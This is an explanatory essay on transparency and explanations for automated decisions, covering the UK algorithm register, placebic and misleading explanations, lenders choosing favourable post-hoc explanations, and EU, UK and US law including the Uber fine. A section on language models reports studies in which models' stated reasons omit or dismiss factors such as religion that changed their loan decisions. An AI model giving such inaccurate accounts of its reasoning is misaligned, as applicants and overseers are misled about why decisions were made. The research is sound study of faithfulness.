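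In *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (2023), Bates, Kennedy, Medina Perea and colleagues describe writing and illustrating accounts of data systems at Britain's welfare department, its National Health Service and the BBC, for use in discussions with members of the public. They struggled because the organisations knew much more than they did, some facts about the systems were uncertain, and the work took a lot of resources. The welfare department and the BBC were partners in the project, so an ordinary citizen would presumably find it harder still. Their proposals, which draw on this experience, include stronger legal rights to information, proper funding, and letting outsiders help decide what organisations disclose. They also discuss when to disclose, since people who hear about a system only after its design is finished have less chance to change it.

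### Who has to be watching

Even a well-designed disclosure needs readers. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, people willing and able to question it. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Anyone could examine it, but its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people challenged the results less because the model was open. If they were right, openness increased trust in the model without leading to more scrutiny of it.

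This evidence comes from the developers' impressions rather than a comparison with a closed model, so it shows that the danger is plausible but not how common it is. Kemper and Kolkman add that expert readers have blind spots. The United States Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed the British model Pensim2, used the same kind of model. That made it well qualified to review Pensim2 but unlikely to ask whether that kind of model was the right choice. One of Pensim2's developers admitted to having no idea how some of its parameters had originally been worked out.

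The argument for disclosure doesn't require everybody to read what is disclosed, though. In the Australian benefits case, claimants relied on campaigners to expose the faulty method. A few competent critics may be enough if they have the time, don't depend on the system's owner and can reach the people it affects. When the British government began publishing administrative data, however, an army of "armchair auditors" was expected to hold public authorities to account, according to Bates and colleagues.

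### Britain's register of government algorithms

Public registers are the main attempt to put these ideas into practice. The United Kingdom launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021 and later made it mandatory for central government. Public bodies fill in a template for each tool, and the government publishes the records on its website.

According to Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, a record describes the tool's purpose, data and performance, any fairness assessments, and what the organisation does about risks. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* also lists the underlying technology and the role of trained staff. These details cover much of design publicity, but how much a reader learns about the translation depends on how precisely the department describes its purpose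 and its measure of success. A department can also publish a record without releasing the model or its data.

The register grew slowly at first. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that it held 59 records in May 2025, more than three years after its launch, and that 53 of those were less than a year old. The timing suggests that requiring publication worked better than encouraging it. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports a total of 125 records by early 2026. The highest count, which the consultancy Tesseract collected by August 2026 for *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, is 136 records from 73 public bodies, or fewer than two per body on average. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs much of the benefits system, had six.

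The tools vary widely in importance. The UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* lists a program that predicts tides and another that narrates training videos. It also lists the algorithms that allocate donated organs, a system that helps staff assess whether people are medically fit to drive, one that decides whether students are eligible for a loan, and one that assesses the risk of fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. Citizens would have much more reason to demand a justification for decisions about organs, driving, loans or benefits than for a tide prediction.

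Some omissions are deliberate. The requirement covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Most public bodies outside central government, such as local councils, have no obligation to publish. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold information that could harm law enforcement or somebody's commercial interests, or help people game a process. These exemptions are understandable, but they can apply to policing and fraud detection, where mistakes can do serious harm.

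By the end of 2025, government departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March that year, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. The service's claim that this gives "a full picture" of central government's use of algorithms is too generous, because the milestone left out many arm's-length public bodies, as well as any tool that a department identified later or overlooked. As with New York's missing audits, an outsider who finds no record can't tell whether the tool is exempt, unreported or non-existent.

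The Netherlands also has a national algorithm register, which followed a scandal over childcare benefits. An algorithm had disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and false accusations of fraud drove families into debt and bankruptcy. When some of them challenged the system, officials told them they had no access to its inputs. A register entry could have alerted journalists to the system and its purpose much earlier, but the families would still have needed the inputs to clear their names.

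### Who reads the records

Before the British register opened, the government commissioned research on what people would want from it. For BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), 32 people spent several weeks discussing algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing. Hardly any knew beforehand that the public sector used algorithms, although a few remembered the one that estimated school exam grades in 2020. They wanted the government to publish everything, but didn't expect to read it unless something went wrong, and assumed that journalists and researchers would check it for them.

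They therefore designed a two-level system. People affected by a high-risk tool would get a notice, such as a sign or letter, describing the tool, its purpose and where to ask questions. Everything else would be available online, with the technical details ranked last in importance. The group was small and chosen for variety, and its members were predicting their own behaviour, so the research can't show how many people use the register now. But their prediction matches what happened with the 2050 Calculator.

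Some of the expected experts are using the records. Computer Weekly has reported on new batches, and Tesseract has combined the separate pages into one dataset, so readers can see which bodies disclose the most. But reporting on records and counting them does not challenge their contents. Critical readers would ask, for example, whether the benefits department measures its fraud tool by the money it saves or by how many honest claimants it delays.

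In March 2026, the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, though its progress log gives no results. Understanding is worth measuring, but a rise in trust would be hard to interpret because people could be examining the tools less, as the 2050 Calculator's developers thought had happened with their model. It would be more informative to count the records that led someone to question a tool, and the tools that departments then changed or withdrew.

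## When an explanation works against its audience

An explanation that teaches people nothing may still make them trust a system more, and so placate those who have good reason to complain. A false or selective explanation can mislead people, and even a true one can leave them worse off once they all act on it. A rule against lying would address only some of these cases.

### Empty explanations

The best-known evidence that empty reasons work comes from an experiment at a photocopier in a New York university library. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a researcher approached 120 people who were about to use the machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour was small if the researcher had fewer pages to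 copy than the other person, and large if the researcher had more.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours out of habit whenever they hear something that sounds like a reason. When the favour is large, they pay attention, and a reason with no content doesn't make them more likely to agree.

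Weller, who worries that deployers could use empty explanations to soothe users, gives only the figures for the small favour. The figures for the larger favour may be more relevant to a refused loan, because the applicant has a lot at stake and will probably read the letter carefully. On the other hand, the lender wants her to give up, which takes less effort than complaining. The experiment can't show whether the high stakes or the ease of giving up matters more.

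The samples are also small. The rise from 60% to 93% means that 14 people out of 15 agreed instead of 9. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (Gelman, 2024) combines the results for the two favours and finds that 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. The gap between no reason and an empty reason is 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance.

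Folkes ran more copier experiments, reported in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), and did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the researcher said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the content. The wording differed from the original, so this was only a partial replication. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than later writers usually take from their study.

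Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones, which described what the app calculated from those details and how certain it was. Two people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

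These groups are very small. The difference may also come partly from a promise in the "empty" explanations that the salad would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. People who saw no explanation did not receive this promise.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured what people learned as well as how they felt. The 189 participants were asked to work out when imaginary Americans should start claiming their state pensions. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also read an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would pay the most in the long run. Another read a useful one, for example that this person would live a long time and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

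In this test, people who had read useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.87 years for those who had read none. Yet people were about equally satisfied with the software whether its explanations were useful or empty, so a company that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference.

However, people who read the empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice cases than people who read none. The evidence that people rate empty explanations as highly as useful ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that empty explanations satisfy people more than no explanation does.

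### Explanations that mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that an explanation can make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which facts a computer should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider whether defendants had been in jail before or had failed to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified accounts of it, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

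| What the students saw | Race and gender included | Jail and court record included | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| A simplified account | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| A simplified account | No | No | 70% |
| A simplified account | No | Yes | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but a gap between 9.1% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

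All three simplified accounts matched the model's answer for at least 97% of defendants. An account could do this without mentioning race because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. As an extreme case, suppose a lender refuses everyone of one religion, all of whom live in a district where nobody else lives. If the lender announced that it refuses applicants from that district, its explanation would predict every decision but still be unfaithful, because it would omit the real reason.

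Other experiments suggest that people are harder to mislead when they can judge the answer for themselves. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system for a task whose results were hard to assess, and those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted it more. But in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation they saw. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none, and most preferred their own intuition.

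A loan applicant can check a statement about her missed payments against her own bank records, which protects her quite well against false statements about her file. She has little protection against a false statement about the lender's reasons, because she can't see how the lender treated other applicants.

### Explanations chosen by an interested party

A lender can also mislead an applicant by choosing which true explanation to send. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that explanations produced after the decision are therefore unsuitable for resolving disputes. They accept that these explanations can help when everyone has the same goal, as when engineers debug their own model. But when a refused applicant suspects discrimination, the lender would prefer an explanation she can't contest.

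Bordt and colleagues argue that decisions by complicated models generally have no single true explanation. If they are right, a court can't simply order a lender to produce it. An engineer could explain a rejected loan application by measuring how the score responds to small changes in income, comparing the applicant with other people, or finding the nearest application that the model would approve. Each method is reasonable, but they can point to different main reasons. The lender chooses the method and its settings, and often the comparison group.

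A lender can have many explanations to choose from. In a public dataset that records 20 facts about each German credit applicant, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every person. The available explanations also depend on which model the lender chooses. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that would reverse one model's decision also reversed the decision of a second model that had reached the same result.

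Explanations can also make a worthless model look sensible. On a breast cancer dataset, the researchers trained one classifier on the real diagnoses and another on random labels. The feature attributions for the two were hard to tell apart, so someone who saw only the explanations might not notice that the second classifier had learned nothing useful.

A lender that discriminates is unlikely to choose an explanation that reveals it. An independent examiner could check whether a lender's explanations fit its decisions, but only by running applications through the system. Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner who can do that to ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by checking whether men and women with similar records get the same results.

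This argument is convincing when the dispute is about whether the lender's reasons were fair, but much less so when it is about facts. If the lender writes that it counted three missed payments, the applicant can check that number even if the lender gave it out of self-interest. She can't test the system herself, and an examiner may never look at her case.

Bordt and colleagues also limit their criticism to complicated models and expect most of it not to apply to simple ones, although they know of no research that has tested this where the parties have opposing interests. With the invented formula, the lender could still compare the applicant with whichever group made her income look like the main problem, but anyone who had the formula and another group's averages could redo the calculation.

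### The reasons that language models give

A lender could also give the whole application to a language model and ask it for a decision with reasons. The reasons may read like a loan officer explaining her own thinking, but they can leave out something that changed the decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on loan, hiring and university applications. They changed one feature of an application, such as the gender suggested by the name, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model cited that feature in its reasoning. They counted a feature as a hidden influence if its effect was statistically significant and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

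In one test, loan applications were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, it gave the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason for rejecting one application, but approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

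In the loan test, five of the seven models favoured women, usually with no mention of it, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. The hidden effects on loans were small, 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that some of these influences may be legitimate, and that their edits to the applications may sometimes have changed more than the intended feature.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. A single changed decision therefore proves little. But random variation is very unlikely to explain the result for religion, which came from 2,500 applications and consistently favoured one side.

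According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a model may fail to mention an influence because it had too little computation to write out its full reasoning, so an omission does not necessarily mean that the reasoning is unfaithful. This distinction matters to researchers who want to know why models omit things, but it matters less to an applicant who receives the reasons as an explanation, because an important influence is missing either way.

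A model can also mention a fact and still mislead readers about its role in the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographic details and dismissed them as irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a dismissal as a mention, so their method would not detect a hidden influence when a model dismissed a fact that had affected its decision.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do next. They gave 18 models pairs of similar cases from areas such as health and business. Five other models then predicted the answer to the second case, first knowing only the answer to the first case and then also seeing the explanation. The researchers scored the explanations as

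share of possible improvement = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% provides 9 of the 30 available points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also worked better than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. *From Plausible to Actionable* is more skeptical, because a model writes its explanation by the same process that produces its answer and has no separate access to information about that process.

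Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

The two sets of findings are compatible. If a model's treatment of religion shifts its approval rate by 3.7 points, people can predict most of its decisions without considering religion. An explanation that omits religion can therefore score well on average and still fail an applicant whose religion changed the decision. Developers have since released newer models, for which the figures may differ.

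### True information that leaves everyone worse off

In Weller's traffic example, six drivers all lost time once they learned of a new road, and the travel times show why. Each car goes from a start to a finish through either town A or town B. Counting the units of time as minutes, the roads work like this:

| Road | Time for each car |
|---|---|
| Start to A | 10 minutes for every car on the road |
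| A to finish | 50 minutes, plus 1 for every car on the road |
| Start to B | 50 minutes, plus 1 for every car on the road |
| B to finish | 10 minutes for every car on the road |

With three cars on each route, every trip takes 10 × 3 + 50 + 3 = 83 minutes. The drivers then learn of a road from A to B that takes 10 minutes, plus 1 for every car on it. The first driver to leave the A route for this road needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes and saves two. But the extra car between B and the finish slows the three drivers on the B route to 93 minutes. If one of them also switches to the new road, that trip takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 minutes. There are now two cars on each of the three routes, and every trip takes 92 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because going back from the new road to either old route would take 93 minutes.

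Weller also describes a version by the mathematician Frank Kelly in which everyone already knows the road, but roadworks add 30 minutes to it half the time. Drivers who don't know whether there are roadworks expect an average delay of 15 minutes, so they avoid the road, and every trip takes 83 minutes. If they all hear a radio bulletin about the roadworks, they use the road on clear days and their trips take 92 minutes, while trips on the other days still take 83, so the average rises to 87.5. Yet if only one driver heard the bulletin, that driver's trip would take 81 minutes on clear days.

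The example disproves the claim that giving everyone more true information always helps, but it can't show how often such harm happens. It also doesn't show that secrecy is the best solution. A toll that drivers disliked as much as a three-minute delay would keep them off the new road, and every trip would take 83 minutes even though everyone was fully informed.

The example doesn't apply directly to credit, because the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, so approving one applicant doesn't prevent another from getting a loan. That would change if the lender had a fixed sum to lend, or if so many applicants gamed the formula that the lender had to raise the threshold.

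Hiring can be closer to the traffic example because candidates often compete for a single job. Suppose ten of them learn that a 500-euro course adds the same number of points to everyone's score. If they all take it, they spend 5,000 euros in total and the same person gets the job as if none had. But the course may teach them something useful, whereas the drivers gain nothing from their longer trips. And keeping the rule secret could favour candidates who hear about it from friends.

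### Testing whether an explanation helps or soothes

Asking people whether they trust an explanation doesn't show whether it helped them. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of AI systems that look up information before answering, found that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Weller cites experiments in which people trusted someone more after a well-meant lie.

Counting appeals from people with and without errors in their files is more revealing, because a soothing explanation reduces both kinds of appeal. Suppose a researcher sends three kinds of refusal letter to applicants in both groups and gets these invented results:

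| Letter | Appeals per 100 people with an error | Appeals per 100 people without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 30 | 30 |
| "You did not meet our criteria" | 15 | 15 |
| A list of the missed payments | 70 | 10 |

A lender that wanted fewer complaints would choose the empty letter, which cuts the combined number of appeals from 60 to 30. The list raises the number to 80, but it is the only letter that helps people judge whether they have grounds to appeal. Eiband and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation in such experiments. Without one, researchers may credit an explanation's content with an effect that any explanation would have had.

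Mayne and colleagues' prediction test could also work with human readers. Volunteers would see one refusal, some with the explanation and some without, and predict the lender's decisions in similar cases. Some pairs of cases should differ only in a fact whose influence the lender may be hiding, such as religion, because an average over ordinary cases could miss that influence. Somebody other than the lender should choose the cases, because the lender could pick those that its explanation makes easiest to predict.

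Readers should also be able to ask questions. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of their law students explore how the bail model treated people of different races and genders, only one trusted the model. The group was very small, but the method is promising because the model's owner no longer decides which question to answer.

Detecting harm like that in the traffic example requires a different kind of trial. If researchers told only one driver about the new road, they would record a saving of two minutes and might recommend telling everyone. They would have to inform all the drivers in some towns and none in others, then compare the towns.

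## Legal duties, standards and documents for each audience

A lender's legal duties to a refused applicant often depend on how it reached the refusal. The invented lender could let its computer send the refusal automatically. It could have a clerk look at the score of 0.48 and press "confirm", as the clerk does for every application. Or it could have a loan officer read the file and decide, with authority to approve the loan despite the score. The applicant would get the same letter in each case, but several laws give her fewer rights if the loan officer decided.

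### Decisions made solely by software

The GDPR's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for it to apply. There must be a decision, software alone must have made it, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 still applies if a clerk always presses "confirm", because the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". A loan officer's own decision would probably fall outside Article 22.

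The authorities read Article 22 as a ban with three exceptions. A firm may leave a significant decision to software if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must let the applicant give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in.

That list doesn't include an explanation. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) note that the right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in the preamble, and that scholars have argued about its force. They agree with those who think the right to contest a decision implies some right to understand it, since the applicant can hardly dispute reasons she doesn't know.

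Under Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR, a firm that makes fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must say so and give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when a lender, for example, collects data from a loan applicant herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data from someone else, such as a credit agency. These notices usually reach her before the decision, so they can describe the system only in general terms. Article 15 lets her ask for information afterwards, when the lender can explain why it refused her. In a 2025 judgment involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice held that the answer must explain the procedure and principles actually applied.

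Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of the data a firm holds about them, whether a person or an automated system made the decision. An applicant whose file contains the debts of someone with the same name can therefore find out that the lender counted three missed payments, even if a loan officer refused her. She may not be able to find out that each one lowered her score by 0.1.

Since the EU court's 2023 ruling in OQ's case, Article 22 has covered credit agencies such as SCHUFA, as well as lenders, when the lender "draws strongly" on the agency's score, as Rijo notes. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

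Under the EU court's ruling, the agency's duties depend on what its clients do. If one bank nearly always follows the score and another treats it as one fact among many, the same score of 0.48 is an automated decision at the first bank but not at the second. An applicant usually can't tell which kind of bank she has dealt with.

Article 22 may also change. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a list of conditions under which firms may make decisions using only software, even if a human could have made them.

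### Decisions that a person also reviews

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, sets a lower threshold. It covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if the loan officer made the final decision. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the refusal.

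When the lender refuses her, it must tell her about these rights. If it based the refusal on a credit database, it must also name the database and the kinds of data it considered. Someone whose record wrongly includes a namesake's debts may find the database's name more useful than any explanation of the formula, because she can then find out where to get the record corrected.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person reviews. It applies when a deployer relies on the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes, although a formula with two inputs may be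 too simple to count as AI. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it will probably matter more in hiring than in lending.

It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August.

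A lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until Section 1 of Chapter III, which defines the term, applies. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use at the deadline, unless somebody later changes their design significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte report that this cut-off has moved with the deadline. Until a court decides the point, a refused borrower would do better to rely on the credit directive.

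The United Kingdom relaxed its rule on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of its version of the GDPR replaced Article 22. The rule still covers only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Firms may now generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on sensitive data such as health records. A British lender no longer needs to fit one of Article 22's three exceptions, but it must still tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, reach a human and contest the result.

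California's rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer can interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must notify people before using the technology, usually offer them a way to opt out, and explain its logic on request. The rules cover lending, but the underlying statute exempts much of the financial data that federal law already protects, so the rules will probably help job applicants more than borrowers.

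In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required lenders to give a specific reason when they refuse an application (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022, *Think About the Stakeholders First!*). The duty is the same whether a person or a computer made the decision. Lenders often take the reason from a standard list, which includes "Too many recently opened accounts with balances".

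| Rule | What triggers it | Does it apply if a loan officer really decided? | What the applicant can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Probably not | The logic and likely consequences, a human to step in, and a chance to contest |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No | Information about the decision, a human to step in, and a chance to contest |
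| California's rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | No | Notice beforehand, usually an opt-out, and the logic on request |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output | Yes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | Yes | An explanation of the assessment and a review |
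| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit | Yes | Specific reasons |

The narrow trigger makes sense for a right to human intervention, which adds little if a human has already decided. It makes less sense for a right to an explanation, because the loan officer may have relied heavily on the 0.48, and attributing the namesake's debts to the applicant is still an error after a person has read the record. The wider trigger also spares the applicant from having to prove details of the lender's internal procedure. But it requires lenders to prepare explanations for many more decisions, including some in which the software made little difference.

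People also need to know about a right before they can ask for it. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

### The Dutch fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for letting software make decisions about drivers and telling them too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts when they detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and the authority found that they also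 permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low.

Uber's signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without meaning to complete them, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A driver might have had a good explanation for a detour, such as a closed road, but nobody asked before Uber suspended the account. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

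The finding about information rests on Article 13, the duty to inform people when collecting their data. The European Data Protection Board says only that Uber did not sufficiently inform drivers about its automated decisions. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a company's blog post, cites a news report that the authority also found Uber did not explain deactivations well enough for drivers to understand and challenge them. If so, Uber did not adequately explain the system in advance or individual decisions afterwards. The authority had not published its full decision when Kaamel wrote. Its announcement didn't include the notices Uber had sent, so other firms can't learn from it what wording would have been enough.

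Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it understates how many drivers the case concerns. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations.

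PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%. The published summary doesn't divide the fine between the automated decisions and the poor information, so it doesn't show how much was for failing to explain. The fine may also be reduced or annulled, since courts have annulled, or firms are challenging, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by May 2026.

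Uber says its policies include human reviews and a way to dispute suspensions. Kaamel points out that reviewing a decision after it takes effect doesn't make the original decision a human one. Likewise, if a lender automatically refuses applicants but lets them appeal to a loan officer, the appeal is a safeguard, but the lender still needs one of the three exceptions for the automatic refusal to be lawful.

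A separate lawsuit could extend Article 22 to much more routine decisions. Stichting WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. In its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, it argues that automated pay-setting and ride allocation also break Article 22's ban. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing 7,508 euros a year on average. These are one side's allegations, but if a court accepted them, Uber might have to justify decisions it makes for every trip, whereas it deactivates accounts only occasionally.

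### Different information for workers, representatives and authorities

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give three audiences different information about the same system. It covers decisions that software makes or supports, so a platform can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

No later than their first working day, each worker gets a concise account of the systems that directly affect them. It must include the main factors in the systems' decisions, their relative importance and the grounds for suspending an account. A human must make any decision to suspend a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. A worker who asks for a review should normally get a reasoned written reply within two weeks.

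Workers' representatives get comprehensive and detailed information about all relevant systems before the platform introduces or changes them. They can bring in an expert to help them understand it, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. National authorities can ask for the same information at any time.

This division suits what each audience can do. A driver suspended for a detour knows whether the road was closed, which no representative could work out from a description of the system. But only someone who hears from many drivers would notice that the software keeps suspending people who avoid the same roadworks. Representatives can also object before the system goes into use, whereas most drivers learn about a bad rule when it costs them money.

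Borrowers have no equivalent. No one represents applicants before a lender changes its formula, although a consumer organisation could do so if it had a legal right to the information.

The campaign group Privacy International would go further and make much of this information public. Its *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* calls for a public register, in plain language, of every algorithm a company uses to manage workers, with the importance of each input. The group also wants companies to break down inputs that another algorithm has calculated, such as a risk score. The same breakdown would be useful in credit decisions, where a lender may give "your credit score" as its only reason.

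### Documents for deployers, authorities and the public

The AI Act requires much more detailed information for professionals than for the people affected. The developer of a high-risk system must give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The developer must also prepare a technical file for the authorities and design the system to keep logs. The postponement to December 2027 covers all these duties, as well as the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them.

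The instructions could contain something close to an error profile, but the Act requires the developer to give them to the lender, which has the least reason to publish an unfavorable one. The lender's results may also differ from the developer's tests. New York City's audit law does require employers to publish selection rates, but not error rates.

In Europe, the GDPR requires a lender to assess the risks to applicants before it begins large-scale automated scoring that significantly affects them. The lender must give the regulator this assessment on request, but usually doesn't have to publish it.

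Australia requires a modest form of public notice. From 10 December 2026, many organisations must say in their privacy policies if a computer program makes decisions that could significantly affect people, or does something closely connected with making them. The country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, describes this as covering programs that "make or inform" decisions (*New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making*, 2026). The policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or help to make.

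An Australian lender could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it uses income and repayment history to help assess loan applications. A journalist could find out from this notice that the system exists, and an applicant would know what to ask about. The notice wouldn't include the lender's goal, its error rates or its reason for any refusal. Few people read privacy policies, so the notice's main readers will probably be regulators, campaigners and competitors.

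### Standards and guides

Laws seldom specify how to write these documents. Several standards and guides help with that, though following one doesn't guarantee that a lender meets its legal duties.

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades a system's transparency from level 0 to level 5, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. For users, level 1 requires written information about how the system behaves, and level 2 requires interactive training material. At level 3, the user can ask why the system just did something, and at level 4, the user can ask what it would do in another situation. Level 5 requires explanations that continually adapt to the user.

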